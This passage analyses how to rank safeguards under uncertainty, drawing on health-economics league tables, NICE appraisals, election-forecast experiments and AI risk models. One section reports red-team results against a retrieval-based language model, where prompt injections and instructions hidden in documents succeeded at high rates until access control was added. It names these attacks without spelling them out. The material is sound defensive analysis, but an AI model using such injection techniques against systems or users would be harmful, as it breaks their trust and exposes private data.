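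In *Stochastic league tables*, Hutubessy, Baltussen and colleagues (2001) developed a version of the league table for the World Health Organization that includes uncertainty. It shows, for each budget, the probability that an intervention belongs to the best affordable mix. To estimate this, the analyst draws the costs and effects of all the interventions, finds the best mix within the budget, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability is the share of draws in which the best mix includes the intervention.

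For the running example, the table would be:

| Budget | A in the best mix | B in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |

With a budget of 1, the developer can afford only A. With 2, it can afford either safeguard but not both, and B averts more harm in the good state. With 3, it can afford both, but B adds nothing in the bad state, so A alone is the best mix in that state. The last row adds up to more than 100% because a mix can include both safeguards.

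The published example, which Hutubessy reprints in a thesis, has eleven hypothetical interventions in three groups, and the planner can choose at most one from each group. On average, intervention C1 costs 50 and produces 22 units of health, while C2 costs 70 and produces 24.5. With a budget of 50, the best mix included C1 in 4,323 of 10,000 draws and C2 in 1,406. In the other 43% of draws, every intervention cost more than the budget. With a budget of 100, the best mix included C2 in 47% of draws and C1 in 40%. With a budget of 200, the shares were almost equal, at 37% and 36%.

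Hutubessy and colleagues infer from the near tie that a planner who preferred C1 because it is fairer would probably lose little by choosing it. The probabilities don't justify this because, like probability of best, they leave out the size of the loss. For the same reason, Hutubessy and colleagues are wrong to write that a risk-neutral planner would choose the most likely combination.

Stochastic league tables can also favour poorly studied interventions. When the researchers increased the standard deviation of one intervention's cost from 20 to 70, while keeping the mean at 140, its probability of inclusion at a budget of 300 rose from 5% to 22% because its cost was now very low in some draws.

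*Communicating uncertainty in economic evaluations* (2012) objects that the probabilities describe single interventions instead of complete mixes. If two safeguards each belong to the best mix in half the draws, they might always appear together or never. The paper's extension identifies the complete mixes that are most likely to be best. It also repeats the search using only the draws with worse-than-expected results, to find mixes that still perform well in those conditions.

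### What happened when South Africa counted the overlap?

*Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* (Chiu, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 interventions, including condom distribution, male circumcision and drug treatment. Each had several possible levels of coverage, which made 101 options in total. The researchers first evaluated each intervention separately against the existing programme. Then, in a second method, they added the most cost-effective option to the programme, reran a model of the epidemic, and evaluated the remaining options against the enlarged programme, repeating these steps until no options were left.

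The order was similar with both methods. Condoms and circumcision came first each time, and both saved money overall, but some measures, including HIV testing and preventive drugs for sex workers, ranked lower with the second method. Among the interventions that cost money, the cost per life-year saved was on average 437% higher with the second method, because condoms, circumcision and treatment had already prevented many of the infections that later measures could have prevented.

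A media campaign that encouraged testing shows how returns can diminish within one intervention. Its first expansion cost $36 per life-year and came immediately after circumcision, while its last expansion cost $749 and came after several other measures. Human review of flagged conversations could follow the same pattern if the first few reviewers handle the most suspicious cases and each extra reviewer handles less suspicious ones. A single rank for human review would then hide the difference in value between the first reviewers and later ones.

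These results suggest that separate estimates can give a developer a usable order for adding safeguards but a poor idea of when to stop. However, each estimate in the second method assumes that the country has already adopted everything higher on the list, and the method never removes an earlier choice that has become redundant. Chiu and colleagues also warn that uncertainty could change the order significantly. They couldn't easily check this with a stochastic league table, because that would require calculating every possible combination.

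### When is the probability of being among the best few useful?

A regulator might want to approve several safeguards and let each developer pick one. This would encourage competition between suppliers, and developers would have alternatives if one safeguard failed or its supplier withdrew it. Epstein suggests that someone recommending r options could look at each option's probability of being among the best r, which is the sum of its first r rank probabilities.

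In Epstein's varicose vein comparison, the standard treatment had a 1% probability of being best but an 81% probability of being in the top four. Treatment F was far more likely to be best, but had a 72% probability of being in the top four. The standard treatment is therefore a safer choice than F for a list of four.

This probability is useful when the regulator has fixed the length of the list and each developer will adopt only one option from it. If the length isn't fixed, a rule that approves every option within a margin of the best is more suitable. Wang and colleagues base their margin on the smallest difference in QALYs that matters. A regulator could similarly set its margin by multiplying the smallest worthwhile reduction in harm by λ.

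This probability is a poor guide to building a package, because two options that both rank highly may do the same job. Suppose B's supplier again offers five almost identical versions, which split B's probability of best. At λ = 1, each version has a 32% probability of being in the top two, while A has 20%. A developer that installed the two options with the highest probabilities would pay 4 for two versions of B. Its mean net benefit would be 1.6, compared with 4.8 from A and B together.

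### Too many packages to test

With n safeguards, there are 2ⁿ possible packages, including the empty one. Ten safeguards give 1,024 packages and twenty give more than a million. If each of ten safeguards can be off, lenient or strict, there are 59,049. A computer may be able to simulate every package, but no red team could test them all, so most of the estimates would depend on assumptions about how the safeguards overlap. Many packages would also differ by only one minor safeguard, so there may be no package with a high probability of being best.

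Dakin and Gray suggest several ways to shorten the list. If a safeguard is clearly worth having whatever else the developer installs, the developer can adopt it first and evaluate the others on top of it. The developer can also put safeguards that barely affect each other into separate groups. Two unrelated groups of five, for example, produce 64 packages to evaluate instead of 1,024.

The developer can also ignore an overlap that is too small to change the decision. In the running example at λ = 1, overlap reduces the package's mean net benefit by 2.8, less than the 3.6 that B appears to add, so B is still worth adding. At λ = 0.5, overlap reduces the benefit by 1.4, more than the 0.8 that B appears to add, so ignoring the overlap leads to the wrong choice.

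If there is no evidence about how two measures combine, Dakin and Gray recommend making the most plausible assumption instead of assuming that their effects don't overlap. The most plausible assumption is often that each measure removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. They consider trials that test treatments both alone and together the best source of evidence. A developer could similarly have a red team attack the system with neither safeguard in place, with only A, with only B, and with both. A developer that already runs A needs to know what B would add. At λ = 1, adding B has an 80% chance of gaining 1.5 and a 20% chance of losing 2.

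## Do decision makers read these displays correctly?

At λ = 1 in the running example, anyone who takes "safeguard B is 80% likely to be best" as advice to choose B will do worse on average than someone who compares the means. The legibility scores from Wolff and colleagues don't show whether real decision makers read it that way, because the researchers rated the displays themselves. Most of the evidence about other readers comes from experiments with election forecasts and from NICE, which has required manufacturers to provide probabilistic sensitivity analysis since 2004.

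### Does NICE follow the probability?

Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, compared NICE's decisions on treatments with the reported probability that each treatment was cost-effective. They searched NICE's website for "probabilistic sensitivity analysis" and got 90 results, but about two-thirds of the assessments didn't report that probability. That left 31 decisions, 16 of them about cancer treatments.

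The decisions seemed to change at a probability of about 40%. NICE recommended 17 of the 21 treatments above that level and only 2 of the 10 below it. These were the six exceptions:

| Treatment | Probability of being cost-effective, by λ per QALY | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Somatropin for growth failure | 22% at £20,000, 95% at £30,000 | Recommended |
| Infliximab for psoriasis | 38% at £30,000 | Recommended |
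| Imatinib for gastric cancer | 41% at £20,000, 74% at £30,000 | Not recommended |
| Ranibizumab for macular oedema | 49.3% at £20,000, 76.8% at £30,000 | Not recommended |
| Everolimus for kidney cancer | 52.7% at £50,000 | Not recommended |
| Dasatinib for leukaemia | 81% at £30,000 | Not recommended |

The committee doubted the economic evidence or the model in all four refusals. If that is why it turned down dasatinib, it interpreted the 81% sensibly, because that figure is calculated on the assumption that the model's structure is correct.

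A 40% cut-off fits 25 of the 31 decisions, but a 20% cut-off fits just as many and a 50% cut-off fits 24, so there is little reason to prefer 40%. The result also depends on λ. When a report gave several probabilities, Adalsteinsson and Toumi ranked the treatment by its probability at the lowest λ, which is why somatropin counts as an exception. At £30,000 per QALY, its probability would have been far above the cut-off.

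A bigger problem is that a committee could have produced the same pattern without ever looking at the probabilities. A treatment with a cost per QALY well below λ usually has a high probability of being cost-effective, so the two figures tend to favour the same decision. Adalsteinsson and Toumi acknowledge this and didn't try to separate the effects of the two figures statistically. They still conclude that the probabilistic analysis was a key driver of decisions and that the cost per QALY was not a robust one, which they can't show with their data.

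Other data suggest that NICE's decisions depended mainly on the cost per QALY. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of all the decisions NICE had published by December 2011. Adding several other factors, including uncertainty and the use of probabilistic analysis, improved the predictions only slightly, and none of these factors was statistically significant.

The committees' written reasons support the same conclusion. Andronis, Barton and Bryan (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation*, read the reasons for 15 NICE appraisals. When a committee cited a sensitivity analysis, it was always a deterministic one, in which the analyst changes one or a few inputs by hand, and never the probabilistic one. NICE's staff draft these documents, so a committee may have discussed an acceptability curve that the document doesn't mention.

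Even so, a committee would understandably find the simpler analysis more useful, because it shows which assumptions could change the decision, and so which ones to question the experts about. In one appraisal, it helped the committee identify a group of cancer patients for whom an implant was worth its price. An acceptability curve combines all the uncertain inputs and doesn't show which of them matters. A developer that learns only that B is 80% likely to be best has the same difficulty, because the figure doesn't show that the ranking depends on whether attackers have a general way around B.

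### What do committee members say?

Andronis and colleagues also examined interviews that other researchers had conducted with 28 members of NICE's committees in 2003 and 2004. Only 11 said anything relevant about uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. These 11 included all six methodologists, such as health economists and statisticians, but only 3 of the 13 doctors. The interviewers had asked general questions about economic analysis, so the other members may have had views they didn't mention. Most of the interviews took place before NICE made probabilistic analysis compulsory.

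Several members strongly supported probabilistic analysis, but the acceptability curve confused people. One member, apparently a health economist, said that some colleagues didn't understand the curves, and that those who did still didn't know how to use them, particularly with several treatments. There was no agreed cut-off, so analysts often presented the curves but "nobody is really much the wiser".

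Another member thought the curve added little and would have been happy with a confidence interval running from the curve's 5th to its 95th percentile. Fenwick and colleagues warned against reading acceptability curves this way. B's curve never rises above 80%, so it has no 95th percentile.

Some members wanted to know the range of possible results, which a single probability doesn't give. One member compared two treatments. The first was estimated to cost £28,000 per QALY but might cost anything from £12,000 to £60,000. The second was estimated to cost £31,000 and would almost certainly cost between £28,000 and £33,000. The member thought the second might be less risky. At a λ of £30,000, the first probably has the higher chance of being cost-effective, so a committee that saw only the two probabilities would not see the risk that worried this member.

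Committee members may also use uncertainty selectively. Two former members told Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016), for *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, that committees sometimes ignored uncertainty when they were happy with how a decision was going, and might give it more attention when they weren't. Two people chosen for convenience can't show how common this is, and a pharmaceutical industry group commissioned the work. If this is common, a clearer display won't solve the problem. A team could still quote B's 80% chance of being best if it wanted to install B, or B's 20% chance of being worse than nothing if it didn't.

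Calnan, Hashem and Brown interviewed 41 people and observed public and closed meetings about three drugs. They describe a procedure that appeared very rational but remained complex and uncertain in practice.

Readers can think a report is clear without understanding it. The NICE member who wanted to read an interval off the curve, for example, might well have called the curve clear. In *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders*, Versteeg, Goettsch and colleagues (2026) surveyed readers of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that evaluates treatments. Of those who answered each question, 16 of 18 thought the institute communicated its sensitivity analyses clearly, but only 9 of 17 thought the same of its assumptions about the model and its inputs. The survey had only 34 respondents, all recruited through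 the institute's weekly email, and it measured their impressions rather than their understanding.

### How uncertainty changed committee members' answers

Tappenden, Brazier and Ratcliffe (2006) sent a questionnaire to 81 members of committees at the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE). It described 18 invented treatments and asked which ones they would recommend. The treatments differed in cost per QALY, in the patients' age and health, in whether other therapies existed, and in whether the uncertainty about costs and effects was low or high. A diagram showed what "low" and "high" meant. Thirty-seven members replied.

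With everything else held constant, high uncertainty cut the odds of a recommendation by 69%. For comparison, raising the cost from £15,000 to £25,000 per QALY cut them by 83%. Uncertainty seemed to matter more when the cost made the decision difficult:

| Cost per QALY | Would recommend, low uncertainty | Would recommend, high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 35 of 37 | 30 of 36 |
| £25,000 | 24 of 37 | 10 of 37 |

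(In each row the patients also differed in age, but age had no significant effect on the answers.)

Claxton argues that a risk-neutral committee should ignore this uncertainty when deciding whether to adopt a treatment. But the members may still have read the diagram correctly. They may have been averse to risk, or suspected that a very uncertain estimate was also too optimistic. NICE's 2013 guidance, which Barnsley and colleagues quote, also calls for more caution when committees are less certain about the cost per QALY. The experiment shows that information about uncertainty can change what members say they would do, but it doesn't test whether they understand a probability.

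Tappenden and colleagues originally planned to describe uncertainty as the probability that a treatment was the best option at £30,000 per QALY. They used this wording in a pilot study among their own colleagues, most of whom knew the concepts that NICE's committees use. They dropped it partly because people had trouble interpreting it and partly because the probability was too closely related to the cost per QALY.

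They also worried that including the probability would create unrealistic combinations, such as an average cost of £15,000 per QALY with only a 30% chance of being below £20,000. But a lopsided distribution can produce such a combination. At λ = 1, safeguard A has the highest mean net benefit but only a 20% probability of being best. Because they dropped the probability, the experiment couldn't show what committee members do when it conflicts with the mean.

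### How people read election forecasts

Election forecasters face a similar choice between reporting a candidate's expected vote share and reporting the probability that the candidate will win. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested the difference in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) with 4,151 members of an American survey panel. Each person read about an imaginary Senate race and saw a forecast for a candidate who shared their views. The researchers randomly chose whether each forecast gave the vote share, the chance of winning or both.

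The two kinds of forecast were based on the same simulated polls, so that 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw one of these figures gave the following average answers:

| Question | Saw "55% of the vote" | Saw "87% chance of winning" | Answer that matches the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the vote will the candidate get? | 56.5% | 64.6% | 55% |
| How likely is the candidate to win? | 59.6% | 69.9% | 87% |

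Seeing the chance of winning made people expect a landslide in a race meant to be fairly close. Across all the forecasts, it also raised their certainty about who would win by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was larger when their candidate was ahead.

Nate Silver, known for his FiveThirtyEight forecasts, has argued that a chance of winning gives people a better sense of a race than a vote share does, Good Authority reports. The bottom row of the table partly supports him. People who saw the 87% were still much too cautious about the candidate's chances, but less so than those who saw the vote share. The top row shows that they also had a much worse idea of the size of the lead.

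Some people confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one percentage point of it. This fell to 2.1% among people who saw both figures. Among people who saw only the vote share, 0.6% gave an answer that close by coincidence, since they hadn't seen the chance of winning. Showing both figures therefore prevented most of this confusion, but people who saw both still expected a more decisive win than those who saw only the vote share.

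On a looser measure, 38% of all respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning. That probably overstates the confusion, because 17% of respondents answered 50% to both questions, and some of them may just have been unsure.

The researchers also added a margin of error of 2 percentage points to half of the forecasts that included a vote share. The margin had no effect on people's judgements about the race or on how certain they were. An analyst who prints an interval next to an estimate therefore can't assume that readers will take it into account.

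Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a small lead in expected vote share quickly turns into a large probability of winning. If a candidate's expected share is 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate is one standard error above 50% and has an 84% chance of winning. By the usual standards of significance testing, that lead is too small to rule out a tie. Even readers who understand probability perfectly have to get used to this.

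### The dispute over turnout

Westwood and colleagues also argue that a confident forecast can discourage people from voting. They tested this in a game with 1,171 people, who started with $15 and played five rounds. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the stated chance of winning was 20 points from even, players were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote. The predicted vote share had no detectable effect.

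It is much less clear that forecasts lower turnout in real elections. Urminsky and Shen, who ran similar experiments, found no significant effect on voting intentions when they combined four studies with 854 people, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size and still matter in a close election. Stated intentions are also a weak test, because about 93% of people in the survey experiment by Westwood and colleagues said they would vote, regardless of which forecast they saw. Messing, one of the researchers on that experiment, wrote in Good Authority that no research the team knew of, including its own, could show that forecasts had changed the result of the 2016 presidential election by keeping Democrats at home.

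The findings about how people read the numbers are better supported. Urminsky and Shen also found that people had more extreme beliefs after seeing a chance than after seeing a margin. People who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. The pattern also appeared outside politics, in experiments about sport, film ratings and drawing balls from an urn.

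### From elections to safeguards

Readers seem likely to make a similar mistake about safeguards. Someone who reads that B is 80% likely to be best may assume that it is far better than A, even though, at λ = 1, B is ahead by only 1 in the good state and is behind by 0.4 on average. Readers could also mix up two percentages, as some did in the election experiment. A hurried reader might mistake a misuse classifier's probability of being best for its catch rate, and take "80% likely to be best" to mean that it stops 80% of attacks.

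The comparison with elections doesn't hold for choosing a safeguard. A candidate who wins by one vote takes the whole seat, so voters have good reason to care about the chance of winning, but for a developer that picks the wrong safeguard, the size of the loss matters. In the election experiment, the candidate with the better chance of winning also always had the larger expected share of the vote. Participants therefore never faced a conflict like the one between A and B, and the results don't show how many people would choose B.

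The readers are different too. The survey panel answered a few questions about an imaginary race, while a safety team or regulator would have more time and could ask an expert. This should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the voting game, people who scored well on a numeracy test reacted to the probabilities much as everyone else did. Some NICE committee members who understood acceptability curves still didn't know how to use them.

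A developer also chooses safeguards repeatedly, so it might learn from its mistakes, but its experience with a safeguard like B could mislead it. If it chose B in five separate cases, each with an independent 80% chance of the good state, there would be a 33% chance that B was the best option in all five. The developer might then trust the probability of best even more, without having seen what happens when B fails.

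None of these studies tested people who choose AI safeguards, but such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers have already run randomised comparisons of displays for health services. *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts as aids* (2004) compared league tables with charts that mark results outside the range expected from chance. *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* compared league tables with plots in which that range is wider for smaller samples.

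For safeguards, researchers could ask participants to choose between A and B at λ = 1, aiming for the highest average net benefit. Half would see the probabilities of best, 20% for A and 80% for B, and the other half would see the expected losses, 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second chose A, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

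The researchers should then repeat the question at λ = 10, where B has the higher mean. The probabilities of best would still be 20% and 80%, but the expected losses would be 15.2 for A and 10.2 for B. People who understood the losses would switch from A to B, while people who chose A both times might be avoiding the riskier option.

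## What do AI risk models and safety cases report today?

Analysts of AI risk have published very few uncertain rankings of safeguards. In one early survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, about 87% agreed that outside audits before release would, and about 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would, a difference of two people. Even a wide gap would show only that more experts expected a measure to work, not that they expected it to avert more harm. The headline results also leave out the measures' costs.

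Since then, some researchers have begun to estimate harm in dollars, and one group has used the results to rank safeguards.

### Three controls ranked by return

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, built a question-answering system that retrieves documents and passes them to a small DeepSeek language model. The documents contained 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked the system with Garak, an automated testing tool, first without protection and then with each of three controls. Access control keeps the system from retrieving the personal data. Redaction removes names and other identifying details from a document before the model sees it. Output rules from the NeMo Guardrails product check the model's answer before the user sees it.

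The number of successful attacks was:

| Attack | Attempts | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Malicious instructions in the request | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Making the model repeat an attacker's text | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
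| Prompts written by a second model | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

To turn s successes in n attempts into a success rate, Moulton and colleagues used (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). This is the mean of the beta distribution from the earlier red-team example, so no leaks in 50 attempts gives an estimated rate of 1/52, or about 1.9%. For the damage from each type of attack, they used a triangular distribution based on an IBM report about data breaches. A leak of personal data, for example, costs between $5,000 and $500,000, and most likely $50,000. They then simulated 10,000 runs. In each run they drew whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, how much damage it caused. Adding the average losses for the five types of attack gave these results:

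| | Expected loss | Loss averted | Loss averted per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $313,712 | | |
| Access control | $18,966 | $294,746 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $179,287 | 5.97 |
| Output rules | $312,256 | $1,456 | 0.05 |

### What happens when the costs differ?

For the last column, Moulton and colleagues assumed that every control costs $30,000 a year so that any difference in return would come from a difference in effect. The column therefore ranks the controls by harm averted, which a buyer could easily mistake for a ranking by value for money.

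Real costs could change the order. Access control averts 1.64 times as much loss as redaction, so its return is lower once it costs more than 1.64 times as much. Net benefit is more forgiving. The losses are already in dollars, so λ is 1, and access control has the higher net benefit until it costs about $115,000 more than redaction. If redaction still costs $30,000, its return is 6.0 and its net benefit is $149,287, and the comparison goes like this:

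| Cost of access control | Its return | Its net benefit | Better by return | Better by net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 9.8 | $264,746 | Access control | Access control |
| $60,000 | 4.9 | $234,746 | Redaction | Access control |
| $100,000 | 2.9 | $194,746 | Redaction | Access control |
| $150,000 | 2.0 | $144,746 | Redaction | Redaction |

A developer that doesn't know the costs can calculate how likely each order is. Suppose the two costs are independent and lognormal, each with a median of $30,000 and a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale. The probability that access control has the higher return is

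Φ(ln 1.64 ÷ (σ√2)).

With σ = 0.5, each cost has a 95% chance of being between about $11,000 and $80,000, and access control has about a 76% chance of having the higher return. With σ = 1, the range widens to about $4,000 to $213,000 and the chance falls to about 64%. The chance that access control has the higher net benefit is about 99.9% with σ = 0.5 and 95% with σ = 1. The choice between these two controls is therefore much more certain than a ranking by return suggests, provided the developer can buy only one of them and the estimated losses are right.

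The estimated losses are a bigger concern. Access control's advantage comes from the two kinds of malicious instruction, which redaction doesn't stop. Access control would avert about 2.3 times as much loss as redaction if those attacks did twice the damage Moulton and colleagues assumed, and about 1.3 times as much if they did half the assumed damage.

The losses are also per attack scenario, while the costs are per year, and the study doesn't estimate how many such scenarios will occur each year. With one a year, access control and redaction would each avert much more in losses than they cost. With one every ten years, access control would avert about $29,500 a year and redaction about $17,900, so neither would recover its $30,000 annual cost. The ranking by return would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show that the best decision had changed from buying access control to buying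 nothing.

The test also makes access control look better than it would be in practice. Moulton and colleagues represented it by making the personal data unavailable to every request. A real system would have to give the data to authorised users, some of whom might be attackers with stolen accounts, and would sometimes refuse legitimate users. The results don't include the extra leaks or the lost usefulness.

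It also doesn't test the controls together. Access control leaves only $18,966 of expected loss, so adding redaction can't avert more than that. At one attack scenario a year, redaction would be worth buying on its own but not on top of access control.

### What the 10,000 runs leave out

Access control and redaction both allowed no leaks in 50 attempts, yet their simulated expected losses from leaks are $3,157 and $3,685. The difference is simulation noise. The exact expected loss for both is about $3,558, which is a 1/52 chance of a leak multiplied by the triangular distribution's average damage of $185,000. About 190 of the 10,000 runs would include a leak, so the standard error of each estimate is about $300.

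The same noise accounts for all of the reported benefit from the output rules. They stopped no more attacks of any type than the unprotected system, and they let through five more attempts to make the model repeat text. With exact averages instead of simulated ones, the output rules increase the expected loss by about $100, so their return is very slightly negative instead of the reported 0.05.

More runs would remove this noise but wouldn't show how uncertain the ranking is. Moulton and colleagues kept each success rate fixed at its estimate, so their runs differ mostly by chance, and the share of runs a control won wouldn't be its probability of best. To estimate that probability, the analyst would also have to draw the success rates and average damages from distributions. For leaks, which had no successes in 50 attempts, the beta distribution gives a 5% chance that the true success rate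 is above 5.7%. At a rate of 5.7%, the expected loss would be about $10,500.

### Nine models of cyberattack

For larger risks, there are no attack counts to start from. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose relying on expert estimates instead. Analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into measurable factors, and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine scenarios, which it sorts by the attackers' capacity:

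| Capacity of attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | Phishing and email fraud against businesses |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; breaking in to sell access to others |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure; sabotage of large infrastructure |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Espionage |

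Each scenario's model has the four factors described earlier, from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack. It breaks the chance of success into the chances of individual steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, all of which must succeed. The indicators are two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench.

For each factor, experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The researchers fitted a beta distribution to each probability. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a PERT distribution, a form of the beta distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

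(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6.

The mean can therefore fall even when the expert's best guess rises. As an invented example, suppose that without AI the most likely number of attackers is 10, in a range from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If an expert then says that with AI the most likely number is 12, in a range from 8 to 20, the mean drops to 12.7. Something like this happened in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large firms, where the estimated harm was lower with AI than without it. The researchers attribute this partly to estimators who thought AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to estimators who gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. An analyst who compared safeguards in this way could rank one higher merely because an estimator forgot about the extreme cases.

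In each draw, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's estimates. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect each of them to do more damage. Combining one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage would lose that link, as in the earlier example with amateurs and professionals.

The main charts show the mean harm with AI as a multiple of the mean harm without it, with error bars for the interquartile range (the middle half of the draws). These bars can leave out most of the expected harm, which is what matters to a decision maker who chooses by the mean. In the scenario that human experts assessed, the mean was above the top of the bar. The same is true for a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, where the quarter of draws above the bar contributes about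 80% of the expected harm.

### Could these models rank safeguards?

The results of the nine models include no rank probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but suggest the results may help with "relative and directional analysis such as risk prioritization". Prioritizing risks means ranking them, so it would be useful to know how certain the order of the scenarios is. An analyst could estimate this from the simulation draws by picking one expert, calculating the harm in all nine scenarios from that expert's estimates, ranking the scenarios, and repeating the process. For eight of the nine scenarios, however, the only estimates of AI's effect come from language models playing the part of experts.

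The ranking would also be out of date. The researchers set their "state of the art" level in October 2025, when the best AI systems they considered solved 55% of Cybench problems and 12.5% of BountyBench problems. By July 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the best Cybench score was about 93%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, which no model released before 2026 had done even once. The October 2025 risk models can still illustrate the method, but they don't describe the present risk.

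Ranking safeguards would take more work because the nine models leave out defences. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that the attackers' targets don't respond with better protection. The researchers made these assumptions because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on the leading models. They suggest that later versions could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

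Suppose a scenario causes $10 million of harm a year without AI and $30 million with it. A safeguard that cuts the probability of access from 100% to 40% would avert 60% of the extra $20 million, or $12 million. Within one scenario, the safeguard that reduces the probability of access most averts the most harm, however large the harm is, but the ranking can change when several scenarios are combined. For example, vetting customers may exclude hobbyists but not states, while a classifier may hinder both a little, so the better choice depends on how much harm comes from each group.

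Experts would have to supply the extra estimates. For the small-firm ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 sets of figures. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine agreed. Estimating every factor again with each of three safeguards in place would raise each expert's total to 200 sets. Asking only how each safeguard changes the probability of access would be much less work.

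The closest the work currently comes to advice on defences is a comparison of the steps in an attack. AI seems to help attackers most with running malicious code, getting into the network and causing the final damage. The comparison uses only mean estimates, so it comes with no measure of uncertainty. It also doesn't identify which step to defend. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so halving the chance of success at any step halves the expected harm, whether or not AI made that step easier. The best step for a developer or a company under attack to defend is the one where a given percentage reduction in that chance costs least.

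### Which verdicts on releasing a model hold up?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does include safeguards. It estimates how much annual harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add under five release conditions, then compares the result with $1 billion. It multiplies the harm under ordinary public access by an exposure factor, which is 2 if anyone can download the model, 0.45 to 0.60 if the public has access through safety filters, and 0.001 to 0.09 if only vetted customers have access. The higher figures for vetting apply to the most capable attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

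The main sensitivity test varies the $500 billion baseline for cybercrime across its 90% interval, from $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year. The added harm, in billions of dollars a year, is:

| Release condition | Lowest baseline | Central baseline | Highest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
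| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

At every baseline, the first three conditions exceed $1 billion and the last two stay below it. Public access would still exceed $1 billion if defenders used AI to stop all the added low-skill attacks, such as phishing. The central estimate would then be about $18 billion, and the estimate at the lowest baseline would be about $3.7 billion.

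The assumption that AI adds between 10% and 20% to the volume of attacks by less skilled criminals is important, but it doesn't get the same treatment. The researchers chose these figures themselves, and because of them the total would be about $50 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated network attack. At the lowest baseline, the estimate for public access would fall below $1 billion if all the added volumes were about 14 times smaller. That would be a large error, but nobody has measured these volumes.

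The verdict on vetted access is much more fragile. It changes if the true exposure factors are a little over three times the assumed ones at the central baseline, or 1.6 times at the highest baseline. An error in a single factor would also be enough to change it. The paper assumes that vetting leaves 0.9% of the exposure to professional criminals such as those who attack large firms with ransomware. If the true figure were 4.7%, the central estimate for vetted access would reach $1 billion. The researchers say they have no source for the exposure factors and call the result an audit target instead of a settled verdict.

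The conclusion about safety filters also depends on an unsourced factor, but it would take a larger error to change that conclusion. At the central baseline, filters would need to reach only the 1.5% of public exposure mentioned earlier, and the paper assumes they reach about 58%.

The model's structure is also in doubt. For professional criminals, the paper uses a 60% chance of success from the simulated network attack, but multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives 8.4%. The researchers don't resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the central estimate for public access from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, which wouldn't change the verdict.

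Because the five conditions share a baseline, their order by harm is the same in every column. An analyst who varied only the baseline would find that vetted access is certain to avert more harm than filters. However, vetting denies the model to many people who would use it well, and the paper doesn't estimate that loss. Vetted access averts about $39 billion a year more than filters at the central baseline, with a range of $8 billion to $78 billion across the interval. If the lost benefits were worth $30 billion a year, filters would have the higher net benefit at the lowest baseline and vetted access at the other two. The paper gives no probabilities for these outcomes because its figures are single values without fitted distributions.

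### Confidence in a safety case

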